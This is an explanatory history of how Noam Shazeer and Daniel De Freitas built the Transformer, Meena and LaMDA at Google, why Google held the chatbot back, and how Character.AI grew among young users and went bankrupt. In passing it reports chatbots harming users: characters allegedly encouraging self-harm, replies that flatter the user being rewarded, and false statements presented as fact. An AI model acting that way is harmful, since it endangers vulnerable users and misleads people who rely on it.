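# Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and the founding of Character.AI

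## What Shazeer and De Freitas built at Google

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas are AI researchers who worked at Google before founding Character.AI, a company whose website and app let people create AI characters and chat with them in writing. At Google, Shazeer helped design the type of neural network that today's main chatbots run on, and De Freitas started the company's first convincing open-ended chatbot. They left in 2021, after Google declined to release that chatbot, and founded Character.AI the same year. The service became very popular with teenagers and young adults, drew lawsuits from families and public officials, and went bankrupt in October 2026.

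Shazeer joined Google in 2000, when the company was two years old, and spent his first decade there on search and advertising. In 2012 he moved to Google Brain, the company's research group for neural networks. These are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts gradually. De Freitas arrived around 2016. In a 2023 episode of the podcast No Priors, *Your AI Friends Have Awoken, with Noam Shazeer*, Shazeer said he failed at most things for his first few years at Brain, until he understood that neural networks had begun to work because they suit modern chips, which multiply large tables of numbers very fast but move data slowly. Most of his later designs follow from that observation.

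Around 2015 Shazeer settled on language modelling. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Given "the fat cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every word that might follow. To generate text, a program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Shazeer liked the problem because it is simple to state, the web supplies almost unlimited training text, and a model that predicted very well could hold a conversation about anything. The usual measure of success is perplexity, which expresses prediction error as a number of choices, so lower is better and 1 would be perfect. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone guessing among ten equally likely options.

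### The Transformer

The best language models of 2015 were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and after each word update a list of numbers representing everything read so far. A chip can't start the update for word 500 until it has finished the one for word 499. This leaves much of the chip's capacity idle, because chips get their speed from doing thousands of multiplications at once. Long texts are also a problem, because information from the first word has to survive hundreds of updates to affect how the network handles the last.

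*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which processes all the words of a text in parallel and connects them through an operation called attention. Translation systems already used attention to draw on the English sentence while producing the French one. The new step was to apply attention among the words of a single text and drop the recurrent network altogether.

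Attention works on three lists of numbers for each word, all of which the network computes from that word. The query stands for what the word needs from the rest of the text, the key for what it offers to other words, and the value for the information it passes on. The network compares the query of one word with the key of every word by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives one score per pair. It then turns the scores into weights and uses the weights to average the values. For a whole text at once the formula is

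softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, one row per word. The raised T means that K is turned on its side, so that QKᵀ contains the score of every query against every key. The letter d is the number of entries in each key, and softmax converts a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The scores are divided by √d because long lists produce large scores, which push softmax towards giving one word nearly all the weight, and training then almost stops. If the entries are independent with variance 1, the scores have variance d, and dividing by √d brings it back to 1.

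Three additions make attention usable. The network runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side (eight in the original), so that different heads can track different relations between words. When the model predicts text, it blocks each word from attending to later ones. Because attention by itself ignores word order, the network also adds to each word a pattern of numbers that marks its position. The network compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. For the sentence-length texts used in 2017, this still took less computation than recurrence.

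The larger Transformer scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, more than two points above the best earlier systems. The test used BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. An English-to-French version took three and a half days to train on eight chips.

The paper's eight authors described their contributions as equal and their order as random. According to their footnote, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with attention, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first versions. Shazeer proposed the scaled scores in the formula above, the multiple heads and the position pattern, and "became the other person involved in nearly every detail". He told No Priors that he had overheard colleagues discussing the idea in the next cubicle and offered to help. He was not the sole inventor of the Transformer, but a good part of the mathematics is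 his.

### Mixture of experts and cheaper generation

One of the systems the Transformer outperformed was Shazeer's own, from five months earlier. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) addressed a different problem, the amount of computation that larger models require. An ordinary network uses all of its parameters on every word, so doubling its size doubles the computation per word. Larger models also need more text, so the computation needed for training grows roughly with the square of the model's size. To reduce it, Shazeer and his colleagues used a layer of many small networks, called experts, only a few of which run for any given word.

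Another small network, the gate, chooses the experts for each word. It gives every expert a score, adds random noise to help spread the work among them, and keeps only the highest few scores. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. Suppose there are four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 after the noise, and the gate keeps two. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each remaining score, which gives 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each by their total, 10.11. The first expert gets a weight of about 0.73 and the second about 0.27. The other two are not run, which halves the experts' total computation. Using four experts out of 4,096 would cut it by about 99.9%.

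Without correction, the gate tends to keep choosing the same few experts, because those it favours early get more training, become better, and so receive still more words. Shazeer and colleagues added two penalties to the training objective, one for uneven total weights across experts and one for uneven numbers of words. In a test with 256 experts and no penalties, the busiest expert received almost 18 times the average load and the model's perplexity was 39.8. With both penalties, the highest load fell to 1.14 times the average and perplexity fell to 35.6.

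The largest version, trained on 100 billion words of news, had 131,072 experts and 137 billion parameters, an unusually large number at the time. Perplexity was best at 65,536 experts, where it was 39% lower than that of an ordinary model doing the same amount of computation. It got worse with more experts, possibly because each one saw too little text. Parameter counts for such models can be misleading, because at 65,536 experts more than 99.99% of the layer was unused for any one word.

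Generating text with a Transformer was still slow because the model produces one word at a time, and for each new word the chip must reload the keys and values of all the earlier words, separately for every head. *Fast Transformer Decoding*, which Shazeer wrote alone in 2019, introduced multi-query attention, in which all the heads share one set of keys and values. In a translation test, this cut the time per generated word-piece from 46 microseconds to 3.8, with a slight loss of quality. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) later recovered most of that loss at nearly the same speed by sharing keys and values within groups of heads.

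According to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, the main model families of 2026, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, are all Transformers, and mixture of experts has directly affected how efficiently current models train and run (*Transformer论文作者Noam Shazeer宣布加入OpenAI*, 2026).

### Meena

De Freitas had been trying to build chatbots since his childhood in Brazil, Shazeer told No Priors. He joined Google Brain because he thought neural language models could power an open-domain chatbot, one that converses on any subject instead of carrying out set tasks. Many chatbots of the time relied on hand-written rules or stored replies, and failed when a conversation went beyond what those covered.

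De Freitas got very little staff. Google encouraged employees to spend 20% of their time on projects they chose, so he started the project in that time and persuaded many colleagues to contribute their 20% as well. Shazeer joked that some of them were ignoring their day jobs. De Freitas also asked people individually for their quota of TPUs, the chips that Google designs for neural networks. Shazeer first noticed the project when an unfamiliar name, Meena, appeared on an internal scoreboard with 30 TPU credits. He joined because he had concluded that the most useful thing anyone could do for language models was to demonstrate an application that billions of people would obviously want.

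This is a fond account by a business partner. By the time Google published Meena, the project had substantial computing resources, and the final model trained for 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes the model. Adiwardana, the first author, is De Freitas under another of his surnames. Shazeer is not an author, but the team thanked him for his help.

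Meena was a Transformer variant with 2.6 billion parameters. The team trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation, split into 867 million pairs, each with a reply and up to seven preceding messages. They removed messages with links, messages from accounts with "bot" in the name, and any that an automatic classifier flagged as potentially offensive. Meena answered a user by generating 20 candidate replies and sending the one with the highest probability.

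The team also had to define a good conversation. They hired crowd workers to judge whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. In response to "I love tennis", "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other remarks, whereas a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The final score was the average of the percentages of replies judged sensible and specific. The team included specificity because vague replies can easily score well on sense. A toy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% for sense and zero for specificity.

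In free conversations of 14 to 28 turns, with the majority vote of five workers deciding each label, the results were:

| Speaker | Average of sensibleness and specificity |
|---|---|
| Humans | 86% |
| Meena, full version | 79% |
| Meena, basic version | 72% |
| Mitsuku | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 31% |

Humans lost most of their points on specificity, where they scored only 75%. The comparison with other chatbots is less reliable than the score gaps make it look. Google's team ran all the tests and had to rebuild part of Microsoft's DialoGPT. Most of the volunteers who tried XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, shared a single account, which interfered with the profile it builds of each user. Adiwardana and colleagues also acknowledged that XiaoIce's makers had optimised it for long-term engagement and emphasised empathy, neither of which Google's score measured.

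The finding that mattered most later was that versions of Meena that predicted the next word better were also better conversationalists. Differences in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word, accounted for 93% of the variation in the conversation score. Language models improve in measurable, regular ways as parameters, data and compute (the processing work that training needs) all grow, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Together, the two findings suggested that a company could improve a chatbot's conversation by spending more money on training. The team thought lower perplexity alone might be enough to reach human-level scores, though they could not tell whether the trend would hold.

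The team raised Meena's score from 72% to 79%, their best result, with a better method of picking replies and a hand-written rule against repetition. Perplexity did not change. Without the rule, about a third of conversations became repetitive towards the end. To illustrate repetition, the team published a conversation in which a tester writes that they are quite depressed and asks for cheering up. Meena offers to talk, tells a few jokes, and then keeps repeating variations of one punchline. The score did not measure whether these were good replies to someone who reports being depressed.

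### LaMDA

Shazeer and De Freitas moved Meena onto much larger language models. Shazeer recalled that it became a sensation inside Google, where it was renamed LaMDA. *LaMDA*, the research paper by Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, appeared in January 2022, after both men had left the company. It lists the two as authors, with a note that they did the work while at Google.

The largest LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Shazeer's biggest mixture-of-experts model also had 137 billion, but LaMDA was a dense Transformer that used all of its parameters on every word. Google trained it for almost 58 days on 1,024 TPU chips, using 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web pages, nearly 40 times as much text as Meena was trained on.

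The team compared models of 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters and found that quality rose with size, while safety hardly changed. They had expected this, because a model that learns to imitate its training text will also imitate the unsafe parts, and a larger model imitates better. So they added fine-tuning, a second round of training on a much smaller set of examples that people have labelled.

Crowd workers held 6,400 conversations with the system, and others rated whether its replies were sensible, specific and interesting, the last of which was a new criterion. Workers held another 8,000 conversations, of five to ten turns each, to collect safety data. Some talked naturally, some raised sensitive topics, and some tried to provoke bad answers. Raters then checked each reply against a written list of safety objectives. The model learned from all these labels to grade its own replies. In use,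 it generated several candidate replies, dropped those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and sent the best of the rest, with sensibleness counting three times as much as specificity or interestingness.

The third target was hallucination, in which a language model presents made-up statements as fact. The team taught LaMDA to check draft replies with a search engine, a calculator and a translator. In one example, a draft called the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne an influence on the painter Joan Miró. Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s, after what the team considered the end of Miró's active period. LaMDA ran two searches, found no support for the claim, and replaced it with a true one about Gascoigne's training in Japanese flower arrangement.

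Fine-tuning improved every measure, using labelled data that amounted to less than 0.001% of the original training text. Sensibleness reached 92.3%, and known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the outside world. LaMDA still scored well below the crowd workers on safety and factual support. Thoppilan and colleagues considered the workers a possibly weak standard, since they had little training and no incentive to write well.

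A smaller experiment comes closest to what the founders went on to sell. The team gave LaMDA one opening line in which it introduced itself as Mount Everest, then let people question it. Raters found 91% of its replies in character and 65% helpful. Without fine-tuning, the same model stayed in character in 85% of its replies but was helpful in only 18%. One sentence was enough to create a persona, but making its replies factual required the labels and searches, and even then about 30% of them contained facts that no known source supported.

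Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged several unsolved problems. Fine-tuning made replies safer on average but left a long tail of rare, inappropriate ones, and the people they paid to attack the system mostly found common failures. Their raters skewed towards ages 25 to 34, and their safety objectives reflected American norms. They combined many kinds of harm into a single yes-or-no label, so a mildly rude reply could count the same as a dangerous one. They also warned that people attribute personality to such programs even when they know they are not talking to a person, which leaves them open to manipulation.

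They also wrote that their approach "does not capture delayed undesirable impacts in the long term", and gave the example of a user who comes to depend on the system. The method has this gap because raters judged single replies from conversations of at most ten turns. A user may become dependent over weeks without ever receiving a reply that a rater would mark as unsafe.

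## Why Google held the chatbot back and the founders left

Well before Google published LaMDA's safety results, the team behind Meena wanted people outside the company to use the chatbot. The main account of what followed is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, available on Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

### The requests and the refusals

Around 2020 the team proposed a limited release of Meena. OpenAI, then a small lab, had set a precedent by giving researchers a version of its language model GPT-2 while at first keeping it from the public, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. According to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, Google's leaders rejected the proposal on the grounds that Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness.

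De Freitas and Shazeer also tried to get the chatbot into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month for tasks like checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with letting LaMDA answer users' questions, but Google released nothing. De Freitas and Shazeer asked for a public demonstration, and executives turned that down too.

The public saw LaMDA in May 2021, but only in recordings. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, played two conversations at the company's annual conference. LaMDA answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto in one and as a paper aeroplane in the other. When Shazeer and De Freitas prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, that November.

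Parts of this story are better supported than others. Nemade spoke on the record, but he had stopped working on the chatbot before the later refusals. The accounts of the Assistant experiments, the rejected demonstration and Pichai's appeal all come from people the Journal's reporters did not name, and the reporters did not identify the executives who refused. A Google spokesman confirmed the outline, saying the chatbot had gone through many reviews and the company had blocked wider releases for various reasons.

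Shazeer and De Freitas declined to talk to the Journal. Shazeer's explanation comes mostly from interviews he gave in 2023, while he was running a competitor to Google. Two of the most detailed were with investors in his company: Elad Gil, a host of No Priors, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His public tone changed after he returned to Google in 2024, and he praised its "excellent, good-hearted leaders", as quoted in Sullivan's *Noam Shazeer is back at Google*. He left again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

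### Google's case for waiting

In 2018, amid employee protests against a contract to help the US military identify drone targets, Pichai announced seven principles for Google's AI, including that AI tools should be accountable to people, avoid spreading unfair bias, and be "built and tested for safety". An open-domain chatbot is hard to test against such rules because nobody can list everything it might say. Google's staff also had a recent warning in Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users goaded it into expressing support for Adolf Hitler.

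False statements were a bigger problem for Google than for most companies, since people use a search engine to find facts. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified in October 2023 that releasing the technology had been "not quite yet responsible" because of "concerns about factuality and toxicity" (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). LaMDA's published results support his concern about factuality. If each of Assistant's 500 million users had received one reply a month that made factual claims, about 134 million of those replies would have contained unsupported claims at LaMDA's measured rate, though not all of the unsupported claims would have been false.

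Google executives also feared that a bad public demonstration might hurt the company's search advertising business, current and former employees told the Journal. That business brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2022. Google's spokesman argued that a research prototype is a long way from a product that is safe for daily use, and that Google has to be more careful than a startup. Pichai made a similar argument in October 2025. According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he said the chatbot still had many problems and had not reached the point where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product". He thought Google would probably have launched it a few months later if OpenAI had not gone first.

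In its antitrust case over Google's search business, the US Justice Department argued that Google had held back generative AI to protect its search monopoly. It cited how fast the company moved once Microsoft began building OpenAI's technology into Bing. The department had to show harm to consumers, which gave it a reason to interpret the delay this way. But Shazeer had given executives reason to fear that a chatbot would threaten the search business. In an internal memo, he predicted that Meena could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, which summarises a Journal article from 2024. The memo was titled "Meena Eats the World", according to a copy of the Journal article posted by the blogger paserbyp (2024).

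We can't tell from the timing which motive mattered more, because a company worried about either its reputation or its monopoly would wait, then hurry once a rival had acted.

Google's treatment of one of its critics also makes it harder to believe that safety always came first. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at the company, said in late 2020 that Google had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and then complaining about it in an email. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. If Gebru's account is right, Google was withholding its chatbot on safety grounds while trying to stop publication of research on the same kind of system.

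### The founders' case for leaving

Shazeer explained his reasoning in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), an interview with Sarah Wang of Andreessen Horowitz. He had come to believe that scale mattered most, and that it would take perhaps a billion or even a trillion dollars where researchers had been spending a million. Nobody would pay that much without seeing a hugely valuable application. Two candidates were programming and conversation, which he called "the world's number one pastime". But he and De Freitas decided there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun", so they started a company.

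Google's own researchers had found that larger models converse better, so the company could easily have accepted that scale helps. It is less clear that scale is the main source of progress. Shazeer told No Priors that better algorithms, designs and chips would yield improvements by factors of two, while money would yield factors of 10, 100 and 1,000. But Jeff Dean, a longtime leader of Google's AI research, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that better algorithms, model designs and training data had contributed at least as much to new models as hardware and scale. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that algorithmic progress had outpaced scaling over roughly the past decade.

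Shazeer's own figures are mixed evidence. Speaking alongside Dean, he estimated that leading labs had about a million times as much compute as it took to train the original Transformer. But he had told Wang that the model Character.AI was running in 2023 had cost about $2 million in compute to train the year before, and that the company could probably repeat the work for $500,000. That fourfold saving in about a year can't have come from spending more.

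Google had the cash, the data centres and its own chips, but it was unwilling to spend enough on the technology. Brin conceded that the company "underinvested" after publishing the Transformer paper and did not take the technology seriously enough. His admission strongly supports the founders' case because he was one of the people they would have had to persuade.

Google could also have agreed that conversation was valuable, since many people already used Assistant. But in 2021, the evidence for demand on the scale of the memo's trillions was mostly the excitement of Google's own employees.

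The disagreement was about brand risk. Shazeer told No Priors that large companies worry about products that "can say anything", and that the decision to launch depends on how much a company risks compared with how much it could gain. Suppose a launch has a one-in-ten chance of causing a scandal that would cost a large company $50 billion. The company's expected loss is $5 billion. A startup worth $10 million can lose at most that much, so its expected loss is no more than $1 million. It may therefore make sense for the startup to launch the same product that the large company should hold back.

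This explains the founders' decision well, but the calculation includes only the company's losses. A chatbot that misleads or distresses someone does the same harm whether a large or small company runs it.

Shazeer also thought brand risk made official assistants dull. If a company presents a single persona, people expect the persona to have consistent opinions and offend nobody. He compared this to being the Queen of England, and recalled that broccoli farmers were upset when the first President Bush said he disliked broccoli. His solution was to let users invent as many personas as they liked.

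Google's spokesman had more or less agreed that large companies face greater risks than startups, though Google could still reject the word "ever". The founders believed progress depended on money and compute, yet by leaving they gave up one of the world's largest supplies of both. The move made sense only if a public chatbot would attract the investment that an internal one had not.

### The sentience claim, ChatGPT and Bard

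In 2022, after the founders had left, a Google engineer named Blake Lemoine published conversations with LaMDA and claimed that it was sentient. Google fired him, saying that his concerns lacked merit and that the disclosures broke its employment and data-security policies. The conversations were poor evidence of sentience, since a model trained on human dialogue will talk about feelings whether or not it has any. But they support part of Google's case for holding the chatbot back, because a fluent chatbot had convinced one of the company's own engineers that it had an inner life, and better fact-checking would not have prevented that.

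Lemoine also said that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, but dropped the plan when his claim that LaMDA was sentient began to cause controversy inside the company. If so, Google came close to a release within months of the founders' departure.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Five days later, James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, was still stressing the "extraordinary range of risks and challenges", Robison (2022) reported in *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*. Google had reason to doubt that its own systems would satisfy people. The novelist Robin Sloan had tried one of its experiments and found that it raised expectations and then let the user down in "a thousand little ways", according to Fortune (2023). ChatGPT also made mistakes, but people flocked to it anyway, which showed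 that the founders had been right about demand.

Google's management declared a "code red" to get generative AI into all its major products. On February 6, 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the company announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA's technology. Google said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years. It also said it often reassessed the conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. The second explanation fits the timing much better, because the technology can't have changed much in ten weeks, but Google now had more to lose by waiting.

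The launch went badly. Bard's answer in an advertisement included the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers had taken one in 2004 with a different telescope. On February 8, as news of the mistake spread, Alphabet's shares fell 7.7%, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. Google's fear for its reputation was reasonable, but the error may not account for the whole drop, because investors were also worried about the new version of Bing that Microsoft had unveiled the day before.

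In March the head of Bard reassured employees that it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). Giving the chatbot its own name and keeping it separate from the search engine was a way to lower expectations about accuracy. Google could have done this in 2020 or 2021 with a small group of outside testers, which is close to what the Meena team had asked for. Google's leaders still disagree about whether they waited too long. Pichai has defended the decision, while Brin said the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things".

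ChatGPT's popularity shows that Google misjudged the market, but it is little evidence of whether an earlier release would have been safe. Bard's mistake about a telescope cost shareholders money and probably hurt no user. Microsoft's experience with the new Bing is more relevant. Within weeks of its launch, users reported disturbing conversations with the chatbot, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of chats, among other changes. Google had tested LaMDA's safety only in short conversations, so another year of the same tests might not have revealed problems that develop in longer ones. Google's stated reasons for holding the chatbot back were unfairness, toxicity and false statements, and did not include the possible effects of months of daily conversation on a user.

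## How Character.AI grew among young users, and how it failed

Shazeer and De Freitas started Character.AI with $43 million in seed money. Their initial idea was to personalise and specialise chatbots, according to Contrary Research, a venture capital firm's research arm. They opened a test version to the public on September 16, 2022, almost eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023, Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment that valued the company at about $1 billion. Character.AI did not sell subscriptions until that May, so the investors were relying on the founders' record and early signs that people wanted to talk to the characters.

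### One model, millions of characters

To make a character, a user wrote a name, a description from the character's point of view, an opening greeting and some sample dialogue. For a grumpy lighthouse keeper, the description might read "I've kept this light for forty years and I don't care for visitors", the greeting might be a complaint about muddy boots, and the sample dialogue would show how short his answers should be. The language model used this text and the conversation so far to predict what the character would say next, so a new character needed only a page of text and no new training. Google's researchers had already found that a single opening line could get LaMDA to play Mount Everest.

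Users could also rate each of a character's replies from one to four stars. The ratings mostly affected that character, but they also influenced how the service chose replies in general. Google's raters had checked LaMDA's replies against written safety objectives, while a star rating recorded only how much the user liked the reply, so someone who enjoyed flattery could reward a character for it.

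Character.AI had more than 100 million characters by August 2025, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the company and both founders. The characters included celebrities, historical figures and others from films, games and children's television. The company made some of them itself in response to demand and market trends.

Shazeer left the personalities to users to avoid the blandness of official assistants. Fiction also made false statements less of a problem, since people don't expect a character such as a dragon to be accurate. But users also made some characters that presented themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors, and their made-up answers could mislead people much as Google had feared. No company could check 100 million characters by hand, and Google had struggled to test even one open-domain chatbot.

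Character.AI trained its own language models. The one it was running in 2023 took about $2 million in compute to train, which the company could afford after raising $193 million. Its founders were among the few people who knew how to train such models well, and renting someone else's would have done little for their plan to fund larger ones. Shazeer had also invented one of the main ways to make text generation cheaper, which was useful because the company gave most of its replies away.

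### How many people used it

Character.AI became popular quickly, but the published figures measure different things. The early figures come from the Washington Post, TechCrunch and the BBC. A count from 2025 appears in PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. The latest figures come from the company's bankruptcy filings, which Rijo describes in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). The filings include a sworn declaration by Colin Adams, who became chief executive shortly before the bankruptcy.

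| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Hundreds of thousands | Interactions in the first three weeks | Washington Post |
| May 2023 | 1.7 million | App installs within a week of launch | TechCrunch |
| January 2024 | 3.5 million | Visitors a day | BBC |
| February 2025 | 20 million | Monthly active users | PYMNTS |
| August 2025 | More than 2 billion | Minutes of chat a month | Kentucky Attorney General, citing Fast Company |
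| October 2026 | 12 million | Monthly active users | Rijo |
| October 2026 | About 120 minutes | Average daily use per active user | Rijo |
| October 2026 | About 163 million | Current and past users | Rijo |

If a student makes two accounts, installs the app on a phone and a tablet, and opens it twice a day for a 30-day month, that adds two accounts, two installs, 60 visits and one monthly active user. Accounts also stay in the total after people stop using them, so a service with 12 million active users can have 163 million current and past users.

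Some published comparisons mix up these units. The Kentucky Attorney General wrote that over 180 million people visited the website each month. That figure is nine times the monthly user count in the same paragraph, so it is almost certainly for visits. An Australian news site reported in June 2024 that Character.AI handled one-fifth as many requests as Google. A search may take one request and a conversation may take dozens, so the company could reach that volume with far fewer than a fifth of Google's users.

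One claim was that active users spent two hours a day on the service. If all 12 million monthly users had done so every day, the total would have been about 43 billion minutes a month. In August 2025, when the company had 20 million users, the reported total was just over 2 billion minutes, or a little over three minutes a day per user.

Both figures could be right if "active" refers to a much smaller group. Two billion minutes a month is enough for about 550,000 people to chat for two hours every day. The average probably describes heavy users, or people on the days when they chatted, while most people who tried the service used it lightly. Half a million people talking to characters for two hours a day would still be a remarkable result for a startup, but they would also be exposed to the risk of long-term dependence, which Google's LaMDA team had not measured.

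### How young the users were

Character.AI's minimum age was 13. Until late 2025 the company relied on whatever birth date a user entered at sign-up, so most of the age data is self-reported.

The best available count of Character.AI's accounts comes from the company's own records. Kentucky blacked out the figures on users' ages in the public version of its January 2026 complaint. In October a coalition of state attorneys general cited the complaint for a total of more than 21.6 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The attorneys general later said that 2.1 million of the accounts (about one in ten) belonged to minors, as Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

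The true share was probably higher. Children under 13 had to enter a false birth date to get in, and from December 2024 teenagers had another reason to lie, because the company gave users who said they were minors a more restricted model. Few adults had reason to claim to be children. The company began introducing age checks in late 2025, but they were easy to get around at first. After it had announced the changes, researchers working with the television programme 60 Minutes logged in with a false age.

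Even an accurate figure for minors' share of accounts wouldn't show how much of the chatting they did. If minors chatted for longer than adults, they could have held a tenth of the accounts and done much more than a tenth of the chatting.

The BBC reported in January 2024 that the vast majority of Character.AI's daily visitors were between 16 and 30. This is good evidence that the audience was young, but most of that age range is adult. The site also had characters from Bluey and Paw Patrol, which could appeal to small children. Their presence doesn't show how many small children used it, since adults and teenagers also make characters from programmes they grew up with.

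Surveys avoid the problem of false birth dates by asking teenagers directly. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of technology, 12% of teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. The question covered companion chatbots in general, so we don't know how many of those teenagers used Character.AI. But the result suggests that a sizeable minority wanted more than entertainment from such programs.

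Most users were therefore young, but there is no good evidence that most were minors. Still, the number of minors was large. If one in ten users were minors, a service with 20 million monthly users would have had 2 million.

Character.AI's user count later fell from 20 million to 12 million, and between the two counts the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats. If minors were a tenth of users, as the same estimate suggests, losing all of them would explain only a quarter of the drop. Either many more users were minors than had said so, or many adults left too. The two counts may also be based on different definitions, and Adams did not say when the company measured the second one.

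### What the conversations cost

Character.AI never came close to covering its costs. In 2024 it spent $13.8 million a month on compute, according to figures from the bankruptcy filings in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million that January. At that rate, all the money the company had raised from investors would have paid for 14 months of compute and nothing else.

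The $2 million spent on training the 2023 model would have paid for a little over four days of compute in 2024. Some of the 2024 spending presumably went on training newer models, but a popular free chatbot also needs compute for every reply, so the company's costs rise with each conversation. Investors see a user who chats for two hours as a sign of success, but that user also adds to the company's expenses.

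The subscription, called c.ai+, cost $9.99 a month. It gave subscribers faster replies and let them skip the waiting rooms that appeared when the service was busy. About 139,000 people were paying for it in December 2024, according to Rijo. That was less than 1% of the service's roughly 20 million monthly users.

In August 2024 Google hired both founders back and took a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology. The reported price was $2.5 billion to $2.7 billion. Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, calls this kind of deal a "hackquisition", because the buyer gets what it wants from a startup without acquiring it. At Character.AI's 2024 rate of spending, $2.7 billion would have paid for 16 years of compute. Most of the money can't have stayed in the business, because the company was bankrupt in a little over two years.

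After the founders and other technical leaders left as part of the deal, Character.AI stopped developing its own models and began using freely available ones from DeepSeek, Meta and other developers, PYMNTS reported. This was a sensible way to save money, but it ended the original plan to have the chat service pay for research on larger models, which had been one of the founders' main reasons for building it.

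Shazeer co-led Google's Gemini models until he moved to OpenAI in June 2026, according to *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Singh, 2026). It is not publicly clear whether De Freitas still works at Google.

The remaining managers narrowed the gap between costs and revenue. They moved to cheaper chips, cut staff, introduced advertising in mid-2025 and added in-app purchases in early 2026. Compute spending fell to $10 million a month in 2025 and averaged about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026. Revenue reached $5.3 million in August 2026, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. That was about 44 cents per monthly user, while compute cost roughly 58 cents per user.

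Wages cost another $2.5 million a month, and the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million. Many employees left because they doubted it would survive.

### Bankruptcy and sale

On October 12, 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American business keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or finds a buyer. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Character.AI and Google had settled several families' lawsuits that January, but cases brought by states continued. Four days before the filing, Horwitz reported in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (2026) that Kentucky had made new allegations in court.

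Koebler reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal trouble. Compute and wages together cost about $9.5 million a month, so the company would have lost around $4 million a month even if it had spent nothing on lawyers, marketing or anything else.

Character.AI came closer to covering its compute costs than "unsustainable" suggests. In January 2024 compute cost 23 times as much as subscriptions brought in. By August 2026 the average compute bill was about a third higher than total revenue, and with a few more years of funding the company might have broken even. Koebler points out that many AI companies have similar costs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have survived by repeatedly raising money while Google and Meta can draw on advertising. Character.AI could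 do neither, partly because lawsuits and regulators' inquiries put investors off, which probably did more damage than the lawyers' fees.

Adams's sworn declaration is the most detailed account of Character.AI's finances. But he is a senior managing director at the company's financial adviser, and he wrote the declaration to support a sale, so he had a reason to stress that the company could not continue as it was.

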